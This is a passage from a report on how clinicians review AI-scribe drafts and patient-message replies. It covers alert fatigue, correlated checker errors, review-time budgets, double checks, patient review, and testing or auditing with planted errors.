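Alert fatigue is the tendency to give alerts less attention after seeing too many. Researchers often measure it by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following the advice. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a range of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%, though these figures come from older studies.

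Clinicians have overridden some recent alerts less often. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrower alert, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of those alerts, and the rate did not change significantly between 2020 and 2024.

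Clinicians who override many alerts may still be thinking about them. For the painkiller alert, they overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such drugs before but only 4% when the patient had not, so they were evidently distinguishing between patients, though not necessarily correctly. The most common reason for overriding the blood-pressure alert was that the clinician intended to repeat the measurement. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore advises managers not to rely on the override rate alone.

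*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 55% of physicians admitted dismissing some alerts without reading them. Although 76% found alerts helpful, 81% felt overwhelmed by the number of them. The researchers then removed less important alerts, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts had probably been doing little good.

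An alert can also be accurate but not worth an interruption. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it assessed were correct in content, but many did not matter for the particular patient. A draft checker has the same problem when it correctly reports that a visit note omits the patient's holiday plans.

### Spending a limited number of interruptions

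A hospital can limit interruptions to errors that could cause serious harm. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but accounted for about 1% of the prescriptions stopped. If the hospital had removed them all, it would have lost 517 interceptions. The figures don't show that every stopped prescription was wrong. They also don't show that the alert level itself changed what doctors did, because the levels covered different kinds of problem.

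Fox and colleagues' results also support keeping the list narrow. When they extended the separate-steps method from critical facts to moderately important ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. In the example of 1,000 drafts, that would mean 59 true flags and 321 false ones. Clinicians who will receive the flags should also help decide what counts as critical, because the software's grading may not match their judgement. In a blinded review of ten facts that the software had graded critical, the physician author agreed about only one, or six after seeing more context.

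A doctor can also resolve a flag faster if it names the missing fact. "Check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" might take 15 seconds, while a low score requires comparing the whole note with its source, which might take three minutes. Using these invented times and the rates from the test notes, a doctor would spend about 12 minutes on the 49 flags from the separate steps and more than four and a half hours on the 93 from the single prompt. The single prompt would find 12 more missing facts, each requiring about 22 extra minutes of the doctor's time. The separate steps would cost about $400 more to run, which is probably less than the doctor's time is worth.

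A hospital can decide what share of missing facts it will allow to go unflagged and let that determine the number of flags, instead of limiting the number directly. *CARE* tests different thresholds on documents whose missing facts are already known. It then uses the threshold that produces the fewest flags while leaving, on average, no more than the chosen share of those facts unflagged.

With a limit of 15%, the software showed reviewers about 15 sentences from a typical consultation, or 29% of the transcript. For discharge summaries from one hospital system, it showed them 236 sentences, or 66% of the source. A tired doctor will not read 236 sentences, so the 15% limit is unrealistic for long records with current checkers.

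The software did better with shorter material in its small trial with three clinicians. Without it, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the missing facts. With it, either a clinician highlighted or the software flagged 79.0% of them, and the reviews took no longer. Most of the gain came from the software's flags. The clinicians' own highlighting rose only to 60.3%, and that increase could be due to chance.

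Software can make some corrections without interrupting the clinician. If a scribe invents a patient's name, the software can replace it with the name in the record. It should make such changes silently only when a rule is certain and the record is the proper authority, and it should log them so that someone can find a faulty rule. It should not silently correct the apixaban conflict, because the discharge prescription could be wrong.

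Letting a language model repair every draft that a checker flags would be riskier. At the single prompt's rates on real notes, the model would rewrite 398 complete drafts in every 1,000 and could add a false statement to any of them.

### Errors that both models make

A checking model can misread the source in the same way as the model that wrote the draft. In the invented summary, a checker that also takes the ward's "PE" to mean a clot will find that the source supports the draft.

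Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten checking models made the same mistakes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent checkers as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of checkers and *r* is the correlation. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.21 are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones (10 / 2.89). At that correlation, adding more checkers would never raise the equivalent number above five.

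Choosing a different model helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or underlying design, and also when they were more accurate. Pairing two excellent models may therefore help less than their individual scores suggest. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge, even when the language models used more computation.

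These studies compared checkers with one another, not with the model that wrote the draft, so they don't show how many drafting errors a checker would share. *CARE* came closer to showing the practical risk. It used one OpenAI model to label errors so that thresholds could be set, and a smaller model from the same family to check the summaries. When it simulated labelling mistakes that matched the checker's own, the proportion of discharge summaries with an unflagged false statement rose to 27%, above the 15% limit it had set.

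Giving the checker different evidence, such as the discharge prescription for apixaban, is probably more effective than giving another model the same evidence. To check "PE", the checker could read the scan report without seeing the ward's abbreviation or the draft.

### When the checker raises no flag

A doctor who knows that software has checked a draft may read it less carefully. A prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how much this could matter. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine simulated patients. For each patient, one medicine on the list was unsafe.

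| Alerts from the software | Students who missed the unsafe medicine |
|---|---|
| No alerts, and students knew this | 49.1% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% |
| No alert for the unsafe medicine, and a false alert for a safe one | 77.8% |

When the software failed to flag the unsafe medicine, students missed it far more often than when they had no alerts at all.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of errors a checker must detect to do more good than harm. If it detects a share *d* of the errors, people using it will miss 8.3% × *d* + 77.8% × (1 − *d*) of them. This is lower than the 49.1% missed without a checker only when *d* is more than about 41%. On this estimate, clinicians using a checker that detects 36.9% of missing facts would miss about 52%, slightly more than with no checker. At 85.1% detection, they would miss about 19%, provided they still paid attention to the flags.

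The real break-even point for drafts could be quite different. Lyell and colleagues told the students to check every alert, but also told them that the alerts were highly accurate, which probably encouraged them to rely on the software. The false alert may have distracted the students from the unsafe medicine. Practising clinicians reading a note might rely less on a checker they know is weak.

The software should at least avoid marking a draft as "checked" or "no errors found". It could instead list what it compared and what it did not check, for example "medicines compared with discharge prescription; follow-up not checked". No published trial appears to have tested whether such a label makes clinicians read the rest more carefully, but the doctor could see from it that the lack of a flag does not mean the draft is right about the lung nodule.

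## Arranging who reviews, when and for how long

A flag about a missing lung scan helps only if the doctor has a minute to open the scan report. If the clinic's schedule has no time for checking drafts, she will check them between patients, over lunch or at home in the evening.

### How long review takes

Few studies have timed the review of drafts. O'Kane and colleagues report that editing a draft visit note took 4.5 minutes on average in simulation. For *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), Murray, Ha and colleagues filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto as each saw four simulated patients, two with an AI scribe and two without. After the conversation ended, physicians took an average of 209 seconds to finish the note with a scribe and 155 seconds without one. The difference could be due to chance, but physicians who used a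 scribe still had substantial work to do after the visit.

These figures give a rough budget for a clinic of 20 visits a day. The last two rows use the invented note with 40 statements.

| Basis for the estimate | Per note | 20 notes |
|---|---|---|
| From end of conversation to finished note (Murray and colleagues) | 3.5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Editing in simulation (O´Kane and colleagues) | 4.5 minutes | 90 minutes |
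| Every statement checked, 4 seconds each with source links | 2.7 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Every statement checked, 15 seconds each without links | 10 minutes | 200 minutes |

The measured times are how long physicians chose to spend, which may be less than a thorough check requires. They could also be too long for some clinics, because the Toronto physicians had to wait about half a minute for each note and then paste it into the record. A clinic could start with 70 to 90 minutes and then time its own clinicians, as O'Kane and colleagues recommend.

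In the Toronto study, encounters with a scribe were only 62 seconds shorter, measured from the patient's arrival to the saved note. That is about 20 minutes over 20 visits, and even that difference could be due to chance. The study's main result was a 69% fall in documentation time, from 329 seconds to 100, which would save 76 minutes over 20 visits. That figure could mislead a manager who is setting this budget, because Murray and colleagues counted only typing, handwriting and pasting as documentation, not reading.

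### What happens to the minutes saved

Computer logs from daily practice show a time saving of similar size. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (JAMA, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe. Those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care than their colleagues. At most sites, clinicians with a scribe had opted in, so they may have differed from those who did not. The logs also can't show whether clinicians saved the time by typing less or by checking less.

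Clinicians tend to overestimate how much time AI scribes save them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the logs showed that clinicians saved 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most reported saving hours every week. Published studies may also overstate the savings, since O'Kane and colleagues found that results were more consistently favourable where researchers had declared financial ties to the product. A clinic should therefore plan around the time savings in its own logs rather than those reported in surveys or brochures.

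Sixteen minutes spread over 20 visits is 48 seconds a note. In that time a doctor could compare three statements with their source, or about 12 if each had a quick link, which would cover the medicines and allergies in many notes.

Suppose the manager uses the 16 minutes for another patient instead. With 20 visits in eight hours, each visit takes 24 minutes, so the doctor is eight minutes short and has a 21st note to check. If she makes up the eight minutes by reviewing faster, she spends about 23 seconds less on each note.

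The clinicians in the JAMA study saw only 0.49 more patients a week, so most of the saved time had not gone into extra visits. Those visits brought in an estimated $167 a month for each clinician with a scribe, which suggests that a clinic would give up little income by protecting the time for review. But an extra appointment can matter a great deal to a patient waiting for one. After a month with a scribe, clinicians in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* were more likely to agree that they could fit in another patient who urgently needed to be seen. A clinic can offer those extra appointments if it also adds time to review the notes from them.

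Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, warns practices not to commit the same saved minutes to two uses. Modi recommends removing other tasks before adding verification work, and putting some of the gains into staffing. Both are opinion pieces, and no trial appears to have compared error rates between clinics that protected review time and clinics that did not.

### Straight after the visit or in the evening

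No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians catch more errors straight after a visit than in the evening. The main argument for reviewing early is that the doctor still remembers the conversation well enough to notice a missing fact. By evening she has seen 20 patients, perhaps several with similar complaints.

The argument for leaving review until an evening batch is that no patients are waiting then. Hurried pathologists relied somewhat more on AI advice, and a doctor who is running late between appointments may sign after a glance. In the evening, though, she may still hurry to finish and go home.

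A reasonable compromise is to split the review. Before the next patient comes in, the doctor spends one minute on the facts that only she and the patient know, such as a new allergy, a symptom or an agreed change of treatment. She checks the rest against the record in two 25-minute blocks, one at midday and one at the end of the afternoon clinic. The total is still 70 minutes, but none of it is left for the evening. The clinic has to schedule these blocks, because scribes alone don't seem to move the work earlier in the day. Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change in the time clinicians spent on the record outside scheduled hours.

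A hospital doctor discharging a patient she met that morning can rely less on memory. Her best time to review is while she can still reach colleagues who know the patient, usually before the shift changes.

### Breaks, limits and waiting until morning

Breaks and shorter working periods reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but nobody appears to have measured how many drafts a clinician can review before she starts to miss more errors. Regulators have set limits for similar work. US federal rules allow one person to screen no more than 100 slides of cells for signs of cancer in 24 hours, and European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a stretch. Both jobs involve looking for something rare, so these limits are sensible precedents, but they are not evidence about clinical text.

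Twenty minutes is enough to review about five notes at the measured times per note. A clinic could start with that limit, check whether clinicians correct fewer errors towards the end of a block, and adjust it. The limit will backfire if the total review time stays too short, because a doctor with 20 notes and one free half-hour will either exceed the limit or rush.

A ten-minute break does little for a clinician who has been up all night. It may be better to leave some of the work until she or a colleague has slept. No one has tested this with drafts, so the case for it rests on the general effects of sleep loss. However, the students in Berlin checked an automated aid more carefully at night than by day.

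Review of a draft is worth deferring until morning if an error could do serious harm, the patient needs nothing from the draft before then, and the reviewer can check it against the record. A letter that proposes a new long-term dose of a blood thinner meets all three conditions, but an order for tonight's dose doesn't, because the patient needs it before morning. A visit note that depends on what the patient told the doctor is also poorly suited to deferral, because the doctor will remember less of the conversation the next day. The reviewer can split a discharge summary, checking the medicines list before the patient leaves and the account of the hospital stay in the morning.

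An urgent item may be held by mistake. A message headed "question about my tablets" may mention chest pain in its third line, so someone has to read each incoming message the same day, even if the reply can wait. Deferred work also needs a named person and a set time. If a doctor holds four items that take 4.5 minutes each, the morning schedule needs 18 free minutes and the name of whoever will do the work if she is off duty. Otherwise the items join the next evening's queue, and a reviewer who is just as tired sees them a day late.

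### A second person

Hospitals already use double checks for some medicines, and the results give reason to doubt that a second signature will catch what the first reviewer missed. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of them.

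In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a "primed" check, she already knows the first nurse's answer, for example because her colleague has asked, "This is five millilitres, isn't it?" Of the 3,563 doses, 3,296 received a primed check and only 36 an independent one. Doses with a primed check had no fewer errors than doses checked by one nurse alone.

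Nearly everyone followed the double-checking rule, but hardly anyone checked independently. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work better. An earlier review of 13 studies by Koyama, Maddox, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking. In the later study, errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it. They may have asked for help when they had doubts, which is a reason to make second opinions easy to get as well as to require them for a few items.

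A nurse measuring a dose has a different task from a doctor reading a summary, but priming is probably at least as strong in text. A second doctor who opens a signed draft sees a finished, fluent document and a colleague's name. To check the invented discharge summary independently, a pharmacist would list the discharge medicines from the prescription and the chart of doses given before opening the draft. Software would then compare her list with the draft's. Her list would not include apixaban, whatever the draft contained. This is reasonable practice but has not been tested. Because it takes a pharmacist's time, it suits blood thinners and insulin better than every line of every summary.

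Other staff can check what they know best. A nurse who has prepared the patient to go home can check the follow-up instructions, and a clerk can check names and dates. The strongest evidence for having a trained second person check the output still comes from the transcriptionists' work in the dictation study.

A second person can also save the doctor time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in each note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Over 20 notes, the human scribe would save a physician 50 minutes compared with the AI scribe. However, someone has to pay the human scribe, and the physicians may have spent less time because they trusted a person more, not because the notes needed less checking.

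### Patients as reviewers

Patients can find errors that their clinicians missed, as some in Healthwatch England's report did. They have a strong interest in getting the record right and were present for the whole consultation. They also have not seen the doctor's shorthand or the model's draft before, so they are more independent than most second reviewers.

It is unknown how many errors patients would catch. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a 2026 review, found that none of the studies it covered had included the patient's perspective. Patients usually read a note only after the doctor has signed it, when a pharmacist may already have acted on it. Showing them the few most important facts before they leave would be better. A nurse could ask, "Which medicines are you stopping?" and compare the answer with the draft, since that question is harder to answer carelessly than "Is this list right?"

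Patients are better at correcting their own history than at noticing when a result they have never heard of is missing. The woman in the invented case might well remember that the ward stopped her blood thinner, but she could not notice that the lung nodule had been left out if nobody had told her about it.

Online review leaves out people who have no internet access, cannot read the language of the note or have poor eyesight. It also misses many who are confused, very ill or too young, unless a relative reads for them. Some patients will notice an error but not want to challenge a doctor. These groups include people whom a medication error could harm most. Age alone is a poor guide to who will take part. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that people over 55 sent 65% of the portal messages at one rural health system. A conversation before discharge,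 with an interpreter if necessary, reaches many patients who never log in. Staff have to do the checking for the rest, so a hospital should not count patient review as a safeguard when it calculates how many errors will remain.

### Leaving some replies undrafted

The same article describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote to her doctor about persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A tired doctor who read the draft first would have thought the advice sensible and seen nothing to correct.

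The example comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a 2026 Dartmouth study by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, but used nearly all of them to train models. They tested the drafts on three sets totaling 700 examples. Software compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

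The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what replies should cover, produced 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but 80% of its content did not appear in their replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures and estimated that the draft would reduce editing by 26%. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was 24%. Much of the remaining editing therefore comes from differences between clinicians, who would edit one another's replies about as heavily.

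The researchers also recorded what the replies contained. The figures for drafts are averages over three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models without guidance | Models told what to cover | Models trained on what to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 29% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 20% |
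| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 79% | 31% |
| Practical matters, such as clinic policy | 56% | 59% | 64% | 36% |

Without guidance, the models gave an assessment in most replies and almost never asked a question, although clinicians often needed to know more first. Because the record doesn't contain the missing information either, a checker that compares the draft with the record would find nothing wrong. The doctor has to think of the question herself while reading an answer that seems complete.

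That is a good reason to leave replies about new symptoms undrafted. For questions about appointments or clinic policy, a draft is less likely to lead the doctor away from what she would have asked, and editing it may save her time, as it did for the Indian ophthalmologists. Sorting the messages would also produce errors, so the clinic should leave the reply undrafted when a message mentions both an appointment and a symptom.

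The case is weaker than the table suggests. In two of the three test sets, paid clinicians wrote their replies with the same list of topics in front of them, so busy clinicians may ask fewer questions than the table shows. Telling the models what to cover raised the share of drafts with a symptom question from 2% to 26%, and newer models may need less prompting. Seegmiller and colleagues also did not measure how long editing took. For topics on which clinicians differ, they suggest that the software prompt the clinician with a theme and leave the wording to her. For the woman with nausea, the prompt might be "Ask about other symptoms or medicines?" with an empty box beneath it.

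### Whether drafting makes clinicians less tired

Supporters of drafting can reply that it relieves the exhaustion that makes checking unreliable, so leaving a task undrafted adds to the problem. Two randomised trials of AI scribes support part of this argument. In one, at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties received one of two scribes or neither. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that physicians' task load fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 400. Work exhaustion fell too. In the other trial, by Afshar and colleagues, 66 practitioners started using a scribe at staggered times. They became less exhausted and spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency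 Medicine*.

Surveys without a control group report larger improvements. In one survey of 263 clinicians in six American health systems, the share of outpatient clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. People who volunteer for a new tool may feel better for a month regardless of its effect. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout. In the meta-analysis, the range of effects on burnout predicted for a new setting included no benefit.

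Time saved probably does not explain all of the relief. Both products in the Los Angeles trial lowered task load, but only one reduced physicians' note-writing time. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are too modest to account fully for the changes in burnout. Physicians may find it less tiring to listen without typing. They may also feel less burdened because they have handed over some of the thinking, as some participants in the prescribing experiment seem to have done.

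Neither trial, as these reviews describe them, measured whether the less exhausted physicians caught more errors. Having to review the scribe's notes can also reduce the relief it provides. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* reports that some clinicians gave this as a reason for not using the scribe. Even so, the trials are a good reason to keep using the scribe to draft visit notes. They did not test drafted replies to patients, so they give a clinic little reason to use a drafted reply to the woman with nausea.

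## Testing with planted errors and monitoring in use

A hospital that changes a layout, adds a required question or protects time for review can measure whether the change helps clinicians catch more errors. The most direct way is to plant known errors in test drafts, have clinicians review the drafts as they normally would, and count how many errors they correct. Ordinary drafts are harder to learn from because someone first has to find the errors in them.

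Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its doctors catch more errors when a discharge summary shows each medicine beside the record instead of in a paragraph.

### Choosing and planting the errors

The planted errors should resemble the ones the system makes. Bala describes a pilot of an AI scribe at UC Davis Health in which one note recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it, another included an instruction to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed, and a third had the wrong dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. A hospital whose audit found errors like these would plant similar ones, and would also leave out facts, as the invented summary left out the lung nodule. If the tester planted misspelt drug names instead, clinicians would catch most of them, and the hospital would learn nothing about how well they catch the system's real errors.

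The tester should choose the mix of errors in advance and report a separate catch rate for each kind. It also helps to give each clinician a different selection from a bank of perhaps 20 errors. If everyone sees the same four errors, one unusually obvious error can greatly change the result.

If the design includes an automated checker, the checker should miss some of the planted errors, at about the rate it misses real ones. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that all is well. They argue that required actions cannot prevent it, because without an alert the clinician has no recommendation to question. That seems too pessimistic, since the radiologist in their example has to record her own opinion only when the AI flags an X-ray, and a hospital could require it for every X-ray. Their paper contains no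 new data, so a hospital would have to test whether this requirement works, using errors that its checker does not flag.

Apart from the planted errors, each draft has to be correct. Two people should check it against the source before the test. Otherwise, when a clinician corrects an error the testers missed, the correction would look like a mistake.

The test also needs an environment outside the live record. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sandbox" built at Johns Hopkins, where staff can try out AI replies to 6,941 real messages from 497 patients. The team has shown that the sandbox works technically, but has not yet used it to measure how many errors clinicians catch.

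The staff who tried the sandbox wanted more information about each patient so that they could judge the output, and a reviewer in a planted-error test needs the same. The software that removed patients' names also removed some names of medicines. A reviewer cannot catch a wrong drug if the software has blanked out the right one, so invented patients with complete records may be better for testing medication errors.

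### Why the error rate has to be realistic

In the experiment with patient messages, 4 of the 18 drafts contained errors. A participant who finds two errors in the first ten drafts will start looking for more. In the search experiments, however, targets were rare and people came to expect none. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research and quality, warns of a similar problem with AI models that rarely make errors.

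Suppose, for example, that clinicians catch 60% of the errors in a test where one draft in five is faulty. If they want half a standard deviation more evidence before calling a draft faulty once errors are rare, they will catch only about 40%, even though they are no worse at telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

The comparison between two designs may be less affected by this than the catch rates themselves. The same shift would lower a second design's catch rate from 33% to about 18%, and the first design would still be better. But the shift might not affect both equally. Unusually alert participants improve the results of a design that depends on careful reading more than those of one that shows a conflict beside the medicine. A test with too many errors could therefore favour the wrong design.

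A realistic error rate makes the test longer. To meet four errors at a rate of one in 20 drafts, a clinician has to review 80 drafts. At three and a half minutes each, that takes 4 hours and 40 minutes, which the hospital could divide into eight sessions of 35 minutes. At one in 100, reviewing the 400 drafts needed would take more than 23 hours, and few hospitals will pay for that. A reasonable compromise is to test at one in 20 and treat the catch rate as an upper limit if real errors are rarer.

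The errors should fall at random, so that some sessions contain two and others none. If every session had exactly one, participants would soon learn to stop looking once they had found it.

### Reviewers, time limits and scoring

The participants should be people who will use the system, working at the end of a real shift. The hospital can base the time limit on how long clinicians usually spend on a draft when they are busy, using its computer logs. If it also runs some sessions, chosen at random, at the start of shifts, it can compare tired and rested reviewers on the same drafts.

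When testing visit notes, participants should first hold the consultation with an actor, because clinicians check a note partly against their memory of the consultation. That memory may be weaker when software takes the notes. AHRQ cites the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. A test in which participants wrote their own notes during the consultation could therefore overstate how many errors clinicians using scribe software would catch.

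Participants should know that they are helping to test software and that drafts may contain errors, as in daily work, but not how many or what kind. The hospital then randomly assigns each participant to one of two designs and plants the same errors in both. A third group that writes its own documents would show whether reviewed drafts are safer than documents written without drafts.

Whoever scores the signed documents should not know which design produced each one. For each planted error, the scorer records whether the clinician corrected it, left it or replaced it with a different error. The scorer also records every correct statement that the clinician deleted or made wrong, but ignores changes of style.

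A hospital that counts only missed errors could choose a harmful design. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error. With the old design, clinicians catch 33% of the errors and spoil 1% of the sound drafts. With the new one, they catch 60% but become so suspicious that they spoil 3%. They therefore catch about 13 more errors but spoil about 19 more sound drafts. The new design may still be the better choice if the extra catches are wrong blood thinners and the spoiled drafts merely lack a minor detail, but the hospital needs both numbers to decide.

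### How many clinicians the test needs

The number depends mainly on how large a difference the hospital wants to detect. Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists, and 5% significance, meaning that two equally good designs would appear to differ only one time in 20. For catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of planted errors that clinicians must meet under each design is approximately

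*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. To distinguish a catch rate of one third from one of 60%, *n* must be 7.85 × (0.222 + 0.240) / 0.0711, or about 51.

That would be enough if every exposure of a clinician to an error were independent. But some clinicians are more careful than others, so results from the same clinician tend to be similar, and four errors seen by one person provide less information than four seen by different people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors per clinician and *r* is the correlation between results from the same clinician. With four errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3. The test then needs about 66 exposures, or 17 clinicians, for each design.

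| Catch rates to tell apart | Exposures per design if independent | Clinicians per design, four errors each |
|---|---|---|
| One third and 60% | 51 | 17 |
| One third and 50% | 133 | 44 |
| One third and 45% | 271 | 89 |

A large hospital could feasibly test two designs with 34 clinicians. Detecting a modest improvement would require several hospitals or a vendor to pool results. The correlation of 0.1 is also an assumption. If it were 0.3, the first comparison would need 25 clinicians per design, so it is sensible to estimate the correlation in a small pilot first.

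These numbers apply to one overall catch rate. A hospital that wants to show the same improvement separately for wrong drugs, wrong diagnoses and missing follow-up needs about 51 independent exposures to each type of error.

The count of spoiled drafts is less precise than it looks because results from the same clinician are correlated. Seventeen clinicians who each review 76 sound drafts produce 1,292 results, but at a correlation of 0.1 these carry about as much information as 152 independent results. Adding clinicians would therefore improve the estimate much more than giving the same clinicians more drafts.

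### Why edits, ratings and signatures do not measure safety

A test before launch cannot show what happens after a year of use or three model updates, so the hospital also has to monitor everyday use. The easiest data to collect are poor measures of safety. The scribe company Abridge told KFF Health News, in a report published by HealthDay (2026), that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after releasing a model. It also compares new versions of its software with old ones. These measures can help a company improve its notes, but they don't reveal errors that the clinician missed.

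| Measure | What it records | How it can look good while errors get through |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | How much text clinicians change | They improve the wording and leave a wrong drug |
| Satisfaction | Whether clinicians like the drafts | They are happy with errors they have not noticed |
| Signature | Who took responsibility | A clinician can sign without reading |
| Time on screen | How long the draft was open | She was on the telephone |
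| Incident reports | Errors that someone noticed and reported | Nobody noticed the error |

A falling edit rate is also ambiguous, as the Abridge records showed. Bala advises practices to track how many notes clinicians sign unedited, and to treat it as a warning sign when a doctor stops editing altogether. This is a good way to choose whose notes to audit first, but it would be a poor target because a doctor could avoid being flagged just by changing a comma.

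Incident reports miss some of the harm even when a patient visibly suffers. Karraz and Shahin point out that if an AI system fails to flag a problem and the doctor then overlooks it, the record includes only the doctor's mistake. Investigators could partly correct this by asking, for every missed diagnosis or drug error, what the software displayed at the time.

### Comparing signed documents with their sources

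A better method is to compare a random sample of drafts with their signed versions and sources. The signed version and the source show which errors remain, but the auditor also needs the draft to tell whether the clinician missed an error made by the software or introduced a new one.

The auditor should read the source and list the facts that matter before reading the draft, so that the fluent draft does not influence the list. The sample should include discarded drafts and documents signed at every hour of the day. The hospital can include extra cases from patients on dangerous drugs, as long as it adjusts for this when it calculates the overall rate.

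In a hypothetical audit of 600 drafts, auditors found 40 errors that could cause harm. Clinicians had corrected 15 of them before signing but introduced four new ones, so the signed documents contained 29. The catch rate was 15 out of 40, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 53%. This sample is large enough to show that review removes far fewer than nine in ten errors, but too small to detect a fall from 38% to 30% by the next audit.

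NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to audit their documentation continually and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also suggests asking suppliers how long they keep recordings, transcripts and final outputs. Without the recording, an auditor has nothing to compare the draft note with, so the hospital should agree how long recordings will be kept before signing the contract.

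An audit can find no serious errors even when some occur in use. In the paediatric discharge trial, reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. If the true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)¹¹⁷. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/117, or 2.6%, so the result is compatible with any true rate up to about 2.6%. At that rate, a hospital that sends out 20,000 summaries a year would send out more than 500 with serious errors.

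The same shortcut, dividing three by the number of records, works for any reasonably large audit that finds no events. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, auditors would have to check 3,000 records and find no serious errors, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes a record. The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper limit for the 117 records doubles to about 5%.

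### Planting errors in live work

Few hospitals can afford to audit thousands of records, but they could also plant errors in live work and measure how often clinicians catch them. Airport security does something similar with threat image projection, in which software in many X-ray machines inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the officer raises the alarm, she sees a message that the threat was artificial and can then examine the real bag. If she clears the bag, the software shows her what she missed. The airport learns how often each officer detects a threat without anyone bringing in a weapon.

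Planted errors might also improve checking, because they make errors less rare and show clinicians what they missed. The evidence for this comes largely from experiments with pictures. However, clinicians might learn to recognise the style of planted errors and get better at finding only those.

The projected gun cannot hurt a passenger, but a planted error in a draft could reach the patient's record. A doctor could also act on it before she signs. If she reads "continue apixaban" while the patient is still on the ward, she may tell the patient to keep taking it, and correcting the document afterwards will not undo that. Planting errors in live drafts would be safe only under strict conditions:

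- The correct draft remains the stored version, and the error exists only on the reviewer's screen, so that a crash or an accidental signature cannot save it.
- No patient, pharmacist, colleague or other software can see the altered version.
- The draft is not urgent, and the clinician has no reason to act on it before she signs. This rules out orders, urgent messages and the medicines of a patient who is about to go home.
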